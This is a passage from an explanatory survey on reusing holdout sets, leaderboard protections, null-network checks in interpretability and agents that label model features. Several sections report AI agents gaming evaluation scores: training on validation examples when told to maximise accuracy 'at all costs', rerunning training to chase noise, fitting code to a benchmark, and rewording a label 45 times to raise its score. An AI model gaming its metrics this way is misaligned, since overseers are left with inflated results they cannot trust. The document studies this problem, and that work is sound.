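Step 2 looks like a replication, and it removes about 95% of the useless variables. The other 5%, or about 500 variables, pass by luck. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, but together they are enough to produce the 63%. Step 2 would have done no harm if the analyst had used new data in step 4.

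Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation would not solve the problem if the analyst used the same data to check first the variables and then the classifier. CART avoids this by repeating its entire search without the held-out data. Repeating the search is harder with an agent, because the search includes decisions the agent made after reading earlier scores.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed to let the analyst do anything with the training data but reach the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. The analyst can ask about any quantity that is an average over records, such as the share that a classifier gets right. For each query, Thresholdout works as follows:

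1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, report the training value. The threshold was 4 points in the simulation, and the program adds a little random noise to it.
3. If they differ by more, report the holdout value with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

If a classifier scores 71% on the training data and 70% on the holdout set, Thresholdout reports 71%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If another classifier scores 80% on the training data and 70% on the holdout set, Thresholdout reports a score such as 70.4% and uses some of its budget. In the noise simulation, Thresholdout correctly estimated the classifier's accuracy at close to 50%, within its 4-point tolerance. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the variables a weak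 but real link to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for releasing statistics about confidential records. The noise ensures that changing any single record would barely alter the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual records and can't tailor a classifier to their chance features.

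The proven guarantee requires a very large holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a formula for its size in a companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Answering 1,000 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten failed checks, requires about 17 million holdout records. Their simulation used 10,000, and they say its settings were too low for the proof to apply but enough to prevent overfitting there.

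Thresholdout is also less suited to neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly. Their training score would nearly always exceed the holdout score, so almost every query would use up budget. The theorem does not require the training score, so a team could use a score from a second validation set instead.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism for competitions, where people mainly need to know the best score so far. If a new submission beats the previous best score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score in rounded form. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the contestant learns only that the submission did not improve on it by the required margin.

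A leaderboard can limit overfitting to the holdout set by updating its published score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the score can improve at most about 100 times between 0 and 100%, however many submissions arrive. Contestants learn only when those improvements happened and how large they were, which is far less information than a precise score for every attempt. With k submissions and n holdout examples, the worst-case error in the published score is on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for an ordinary leaderboard.

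Choosing a margin in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It requires an improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the per-example differences between the two submissions. They tried their voting attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among that many random submissions. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the top ten barely changed order.

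The Ladder still leaks some information. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the published best score, and proposes releasing a noisier estimate of that score. A contestant with several accounts can also learn more than the Ladder is meant to reveal. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory that gave each of ten cooperating agents an account might therefore need about ten times as many test examples.

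### How many queries are safe

*The Generic Holdout* compares how the number of safe queries grows with the number of examples, n. The table also includes the Ladder, and all the growth rates assume a fixed accuracy.

| How the analyst uses the holdout set | Growth in safe queries | Rough effect of doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| All tests planned in advance | Exponential in n | Squares the number |
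| Tests chosen after seeing exact scores | Linear in n | Doubles it |
| Thresholdout | Exponential in total, but failed checks only quadratic | Squares the total and quadruples the failed checks |
| Ladder | Exponential, but only for the best score so far | Squares the number |

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm that must accurately answer every adaptive query can do much better than quadratic. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't estimate every submission's score.

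These figures are for the worst case, in which the analyst uses each score in the most damaging way. Two studies from 2019 suggest that ordinary researchers did much less harm.

### New test images for old models

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check them under nearly the same instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research on the new images.

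Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. But the ranking largely held. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, the fourth-ranked model came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

Recht and colleagues found that later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones when moved from the old test images to new ones. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7 points. If researchers had overfitted the old images, later models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning.

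They concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. To test this, they built more ImageNet test sets from images that a larger share of workers had matched to the intended label. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the easiest set than on the original test, but 11.8 points lower on the main set. The labels were correct in both sets, so small choices in selecting images could account for the whole drop.

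This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but it doesn't rule out all overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by a similar amount without changing their ranking. The figure of 1.7 should also be interpreted cautiously, because the best CIFAR-10 models scored about 98% on the old test, which left little room for differences between them. A harder test would spread them out even if some had overfitted slightly.

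### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition, and their private scores decide the final ranking. When the split is random, a gap between the two scores can't come from harder examples, which could explain a gap on ImageNet.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was less than 2 points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, showed little sign of overfitting, but its public test set contained almost 250,000 examples.

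Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data properly at random. The others had test sets that were small or effectively small. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

They also found smaller effects. Among the top tenth of submissions in one large competition, the public score overstated the private one by about a point. In the four largest competitions, gaps between the two scores that were too big to be easily explained by chance were more common among top submissions than among teams' first submissions. Some contestants had probably overfitted, but too little to change what anyone would conclude from the competition. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of the site, likewise finds that public and private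 scores move together, with some exceptions.

One exception resembles the work of an agent. In a contest on Higgs boson data, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth place on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had said it was adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

### Would the same protections work for agents?

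Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, and contestants know that a hidden score will decide the prize, so they have good reason not to chase the public score too hard. An agent told only to maximise the returned score has no such reason, and it may not face a submission limit either. Anthropic set no limit for the Claude agents in its automated alignment research.

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may unknowingly imitate the Ladder. If they switch methods only when the new one is clearly better, they ignore most of the small fluctuations that cause overfitting. An agent can be made to work this way, but many don't. The agents that reran near-identical training in Owen and Bye's evaluation were looking for the small fluctuations that the Ladder hides.

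This protection also weakens when a benchmark reports many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that let users choose how to weight several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks. A submission that is not the best overall can still be the best under some weighting, so the leaderboard has many more chances to reveal information about the test set. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the test set has to grow with √k.

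Allouah and Duchi attacked four real language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions, each a random rule for sending some questions to one model and the rest to another. They counted a submission as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, and in 49% when it revealed only new record averages. This was a deliberate attack, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

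Another explanation is that models are similar. If two classifiers are right and wrong on mostly the same images, luck can separate their scores only on the few images where they differ. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that image classifiers are very similar in this way and that this lets a test set be reused more times, but leaves open whether the same is true of other tasks. An agent that keeps editing one training script probably gets this protection too, but may lose it by switching between unrelated methods or by combining many weak models, as the voting attack does.

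Repeated use of a holdout set also leaks less information when the task has more possible answers. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is almost never right, so an attacker learns little from its score. A yes-or-no task, such as judging whether a response is harmful, has much less of this protection.

The explanation tested most directly on agents is that good methods have short descriptions. An agent may read hundreds of scores, but if its final method fits in one sentence, that method can contain little information from the test set. The mathematics is the same as for the voting attack. A thousand keep-or-discard decisions allow 2^1,000 possible final submissions, but a short description allows far fewer, so it is less likely that one of them scores misleadingly well by chance.

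### What agents did in 2026

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Each agent made as many as several hundred attempts and saw only its score on a validation set. The researchers also scored the models on a separate holdout set hidden from the agents. The two scores stayed close on all eight tasks.

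Bertran and colleagues then tested the short-description idea. They had another agent summarise each improved method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. At 38 of 41 points in the search, the fresh agent scored no more than 5% below the original. In another experiment, the searching agent was told only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best, and it did as well as agents that saw exact scores.

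Bertran and colleagues got the same agents to overfit by giving them the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". In several tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points in the search, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents with short summaries could not reproduce any of these 38 inflated results.

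The experiments don't show what happens when an agent sees only scores but is under strong pressure to raise them on a small test set. In the reassuring runs, the agents had a neutral prompt, saw only scores and had at least 5,000 validation examples. With 5,000 yes-or-no examples, even the voting attack could inflate a score by only 5 or 6 points after 300 random submissions, compared with about 17 points with 500 examples.

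Because scoring was noisy, earlier agents on *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of Kaggle competitions adapted for AI, often submitted the wrong attempt. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that these agents would have won medals in 9 to 13% more of their runs if they had chosen by test score instead of validation score. This difference somewhat overstates the harm, because choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test set.

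Hambardzumyan and colleagues built an agent that trains on 80% of the labelled data. During the search, a separate program scores every attempt on the same 10%, and it then uses the last 10% to choose the final one. The agent never sees the labels in either part. Its average percentile against human contestants rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72, so longer searching did not make it worse. They conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier agents came from noisy evaluation, such as bugs and lucky data splits, and not from memorising data. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but an agent that picks its final attempt because of a lucky split still overstates its progress.

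*Athanor* (2026) shows how common such luck can be. Its agents improved language models over several days and evaluated 23 saved versions more than once, with different random seeds. In 19 of the 23 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If first scores were unbiased, this would happen in 19 or more cases about once in 800 times.

An agent can also fit its code to a benchmark without being told to cheat, as *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found with language models that repeatedly rewrote programs to raise a score. People may not be able to spot this by reading the solution. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents optimised a score on recordings of Quran recitation, and the researchers then tested the solutions on recordings the agents had never used. Before the test, they wrote down a prediction that the solution from one agent, Codex, would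 fail on the new data, but the core of its method transferred best.

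## Explanations found in networks that have learned nothing

A holdout set can show that a pattern is not an accident of one dataset, but not that the network learned it. A network's activity also reflects its input and its layout, and patterns that come from those will appear in new data too. To find out what training contributed, researchers can run the same analysis on a null network, which lacks the mechanism they are looking for. The usual choice is a copy with random weights. A well-known brain imaging experiment used a dead fish for the same purpose.

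### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photograph and rest periods, with a threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

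At a threshold of 0.001, 8,064 tests should produce about 8 false positives on average. Standard processing also blends each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like an active brain region. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant articles published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 skipped this correction. They also warned that the correction does not fix the inflated effect sizes that arise when researchers pick the voxels with the highest correlation and then report that correlation. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correction.

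### Film reviews and a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a copy of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing about language. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activity over the words of a sentence. They took the principal components of each layer, which are the directions in which its activity varies most, and correlated each one with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

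The correlations are the easy case to explain, as the paper points out. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass a significance test, and correlations this weak are unlikely to survive a correction for the number of components tested.

The probe's accuracy is real, and it would hold on new reviews. Even a random BERT gives each word its own vector, and enough of that information can survive the random layers for a probe to detect words such as "awful" and "superb". The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

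*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error, where the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or where nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
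- A mismatch between measurement and claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from a network and reports that the network computes it.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces estimation error, and testing on null networks reveals many cases where what was measured doesn't match what was claimed. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem.

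### Readable features in random transformers

A common view is that single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. A language model can then label each feature, and a label scores highly if it predicts where the feature is active.

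In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In the second, they replaced everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the input had no stable link to the text.

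In the largest model, labels for a sample of 100 features per SAE scored about as well on the random versions as on the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, so the gap narrowed as models grew.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. A label such as "the word Tuesday" is easy to write and predicts such a feature very well, so a dictionary can get a high average score even if its features only detect particular words.

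A simple calculation shows why a random network contains such features. Suppose that each input x comes from a few active causes z, which a matrix D combines, plus some noise. A layer with random weights W then gives

Wx = W(Dz + noise) = (WD)z + W × noise

After a purely linear random layer, the same few causes are still active and only the directions that represent them have changed, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers are not purely linear, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can also make their input look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more.

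This calculation also supports the main reply to the salmon comparison, which is that the dead fish had no information about the photographs, whereas a random network contains a scrambled copy of its input. An SAE that finds a "Tuesday" feature in a random network has found real information about the input. Heap and colleagues accept this, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. But their result means that a high average label score is weak evidence of learning. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, lists separating learned computation from structure in the data as an open problem.

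Some methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Earlier studies found that label scores separated the two when the networks had only one layer, and that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in a model's individual dimensions without training an SAE, ran its search on random versions of three language models. None of 175 candidates reached the cut-off in two of the models, and 11 did in the third. Because results differ between methods, researchers have to run the comparison for each one.

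Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, on a test of whether editing a feature changes the model's output as intended.

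Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. Heap and colleagues had used TopK for their main experiments, so their result does not depend on a weaker design.

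### One behaviour, thousands of circuits

A random network is the wrong comparison when the network has clearly learned the task and the question is how. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this question in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

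The researchers first deleted every possible combination of parts, checked whether the remainder still computed XOR, and found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates (such as AND and OR) that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of about 536 per circuit, or roughly 45,500 explanations in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

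Some of these explanations may differ only in trivial ways, such as an idle connection, but Méloux and colleagues judge most of them incompatible. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would not narrow this list of circuits, because none of the matches is a chance result. More data of the same kind would not help either, since all the circuits give the right answers. An agent that stops at the first circuit that works will report something accurate, but it could have found a different circuit, and explained the network differently, if it had searched in a different order.

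Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify a single correct one, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, so an explanation that uses only A is as simple as one that uses only B. Both explanations are incomplete, and removing only A would not disable the behaviour.

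Further experiments settle which explanation is correct. If a researcher sets the input to 0 and forces A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves the one that includes both. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but finding ones that would separate rival explanations in a large network is an unsolved problem.

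Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions, and an engineer may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them predict and control a model. This is reasonable if the explanation comes with a testable claim about prediction or control, but it does not justify writing that a model "uses" one particular algorithm.

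The networks in these experiments were tiny, and the problem could be smaller in language models that have to use their capacity efficiently. Méloux and colleagues reply that this needs to be demonstrated. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Matching an algorithm to a network that can't do the task

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to show that a network implements an algorithm, because it compares the two under interventions. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, picks out the activity thought to encode one of the algorithm's variables, and copies it from the second run into the first. The network's output should then change exactly as the algorithm's would if the same variable were swapped. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

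A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates in which the variable has a place of its own. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

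- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The proof works because a layer's activity identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and produce activity that makes the network give that answer, so the network only carries the map's result to the output.

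The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised Pythia models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, and these models could not, so the result goes beyond the theorem. On a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, a small random network reached over 80%.

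These accuracies came from held-out examples, so an ordinary holdout set did not expose the problem. Sutter and colleagues exposed it by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another, which gave low accuracy. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, and a holdout set that contains the same names cannot reveal that.

Defenders of causal abstraction can also keep the restriction to linear maps. In the name experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability improved during training, while the more complicated maps were near-perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. That is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, but it is partly circular, because researchers who search only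 with linear maps are unlikely to find non-linear storage. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they may do some of the computing.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matched intervention, this does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

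### How to test against a null network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general test, which works as follows:

1. Choose the score that supports the claim, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Build a set of null networks with the same architecture. Randomise whatever the claim attributes to training, and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the identical pipeline on each null network, including training a new probe or SAE.
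4. Count how many null networks score at least as high as the real one. If k of B null networks do, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).
5. Report how far the real score exceeds the null scores, as well as how far it exceeds guessing.

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small set can support a finding.

The paper applied this test to a trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random copies of the network. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the difference grew in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the individual words.

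A third experiment used a Pythia model's activity on place names to predict latitude and longitude. The null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else, so the comparison isolated what the layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers gave a final figure well above 38%. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but a researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited them with location information that was mostly in the embeddings.

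The choice of null can decide the result. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts in networks trained to solve equations. Its nulls were untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and it counted a result only if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of theirs. It rejected a permutation test as too easy. Shuffling a concept's values across positions makes them jagged, while almost everything these networks compute is smooth, so every concept passed.

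A null can also narrow a claim without overturning it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a way to detect from a model's SAE features that it has been fine-tuned. The paper repeats the analysis with random directions in place of the SAE's features, and the detection still works. It keeps the claim that fine-tuning is detectable but drops any suggestion that detection depends on the SAE's features.

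Running the identical pipeline matters most when the analysis includes a search. If an agent probes 12 layers and reports the best, that result should be compared with the best of 12 layers in each null network. Comparing layer by layer would require a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0042, and reaching that takes at least 239 null networks. An agent that chooses its own experiments is part of the pipeline, so it should get the same instructions and budget for every network, real or null, and no hint about which one is real.

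*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which covers methods for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output, calls randomisation checks such as comparison with null networks necessary but not sufficient. These checks can show that training raised an explanation's score, but they can't distinguish between two incompatible explanations of the same network that have the same score, because both will get the same p-value.

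### Tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests that compare a proposed circuit with the rest of the trained model. They applied three strict tests to two circuits built into networks by hand, where the right answer was known, and to four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remainder's performance is still related to the full model's. The minimality test looks for connections that matter no more than ones added at random.

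| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (completing a sentence with the right name) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

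Shi and colleagues also used a more lenient test, which a circuit passes if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 96 of 100 random circuits from the same model. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that contained up to 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. Both were larger than necessary, though, since removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's had little effect.

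A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no problem. Problems are harder to detect with a small dataset, so a pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

The comparison with random circuits also doesn't account for the search that produced the candidate. The best of 50 randomly drawn circuits will, on average, beat about 98% of random circuits. It would reproduce the model's behaviour better than most, but that is weak evidence that it is the model's mechanism. A fairer comparison would run the same search on a null network and measure how good a circuit it finds there.

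Tests that remove a circuit can mislead in another way. Shi and colleagues tested the indirect-object and greater-than circuits by replacing the removed activity with activity from a similar prompt, and found that removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the removed activity to zero instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

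None of these tests checks the description of what each part of a circuit does. If a researcher or agent found the right connections but misdescribed every attention head, the circuit would still pass.

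## Agents that label features inside a model

Researchers usually give each feature a short label that describes what it responds to, such as "names of months". A sparse autoencoder can produce hundreds of thousands of features for one layer, too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. Some now use agents that run experiments on a feature before describing it. Such an agent can try dozens of labels and keep the one with the best score.

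### How automatic labelling works

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and most later systems follow it:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and collect the passages where the feature is most active.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, with the active words marked, and ask what they have in common.
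3. Give the resulting label to a scoring model that can't see the feature's activity, and ask it to predict where the feature is active. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Delphi, a widely used labelling library from the research group EleutherAI, asks a scoring model two kinds of yes-or-no question. For the detection score, the model uses the label to predict whether a whole passage activates the feature. For the fuzzing score, it judges whether the words highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active. It isn't evidence that the network learned the feature, because labels for networks with random weights can score about as well.

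A label can also score well while missing exceptions. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 artificial functions with known answers, such as one that returns the capital of any country outside South America and "undefined" for the rest. An agent that chose its own inputs and revised its description after seeing the outputs did better than methods that only read prepared examples, but the best version still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. About 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries are in South America, so a label that left out the exception would still predict the right output for about 94% of countries.

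MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied the same idea to networks that process images. The agent can retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate new ones, edit them and measure the neuron's response. So it can check whether a neuron that responds to dogs on grass still responds when the grass is removed. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds of experiments.

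### An agent that did no better than the standard labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026), in a study posted on LessWrong, tested whether an agent could improve on Delphi's labels for features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They first read Delphi's labels for 50 features and judged that 19 failed their criteria, which included accuracy, clear scope and readability. Seven labels did not match the range of text that activated the feature. Another seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about what the model would write next. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or far too long, including one that used 89 words for a pattern the researchers could describe in 14. With only 50 features, the true failure rate could be from about a quarter to a half.

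One source of these failures is the choice of passages. A labeller that sees only the passages where a feature activates most strongly is describing an unusual sample. Those passages often suggest a clean pattern, but more than 98% of the feature's activations are weaker and look much noisier.

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools to correct this. It could sample passages from the feature's whole range of activity, write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, and amplify the feature to see how the model's output changed. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video", but the agent tested it with sentences about music videos and found that it was about recorded evidence. Delphi had attributed another feature to the word "on", and the agent correctly traced it to nouns related to television.

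They then compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. The third score in the table, embedding, measures similarity in meaning.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

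Delphi and the agent each won 13 features, so the two-point difference between their averages is weak evidence that either is better. The sample is small and comes from one layer of one model. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to retain its earlier findings during long runs. A stronger model might have used the same tools better.

The agent's behaviour is more informative than its average score. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then rephrased its label 45 times trying to raise its score by 2%, without investigating the feature any further. In several runs, it found a correct explanation partway through and then refined it into a worse one. It rarely used the tool for amplifying features because the results did not raise its score, although the tool could have revealed labels that wrongly described the input.

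The researchers were searching too, as they revised the agent's instructions. Over these revisions, the agent's labels came to resemble Delphi's because the scorer gave that style higher scores. Finally, the researchers wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the label with the highest score. The script outscored both Delphi and the agent, although they don't report by how much.

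### Lucky labels or a bad scorer

These results have two plausible explanations. The search may have overfitted the scorer, so that the winning labels scored well partly by chance. Or the scorer may penalise accurate labels, in which case even a perfect search would choose the wrong ones.

Luck could easily account for the gain the agent was seeking. If all 45 wordings were equally good, and rewording a label randomly moved its score up or down, typically by one point, the best of the 45 would score about 2.2 points above their average.

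The script had a similar advantage. Parkhamchuk and Payne report the best score on each group of features, and these scores average about 85.5% over the 27 features. Choosing among existing labels after seeing their scores is enough to produce this average, which is almost two points above Delphi's. Some of the gain may be real, because different strategies could suit different features, but some of it is probably luck.

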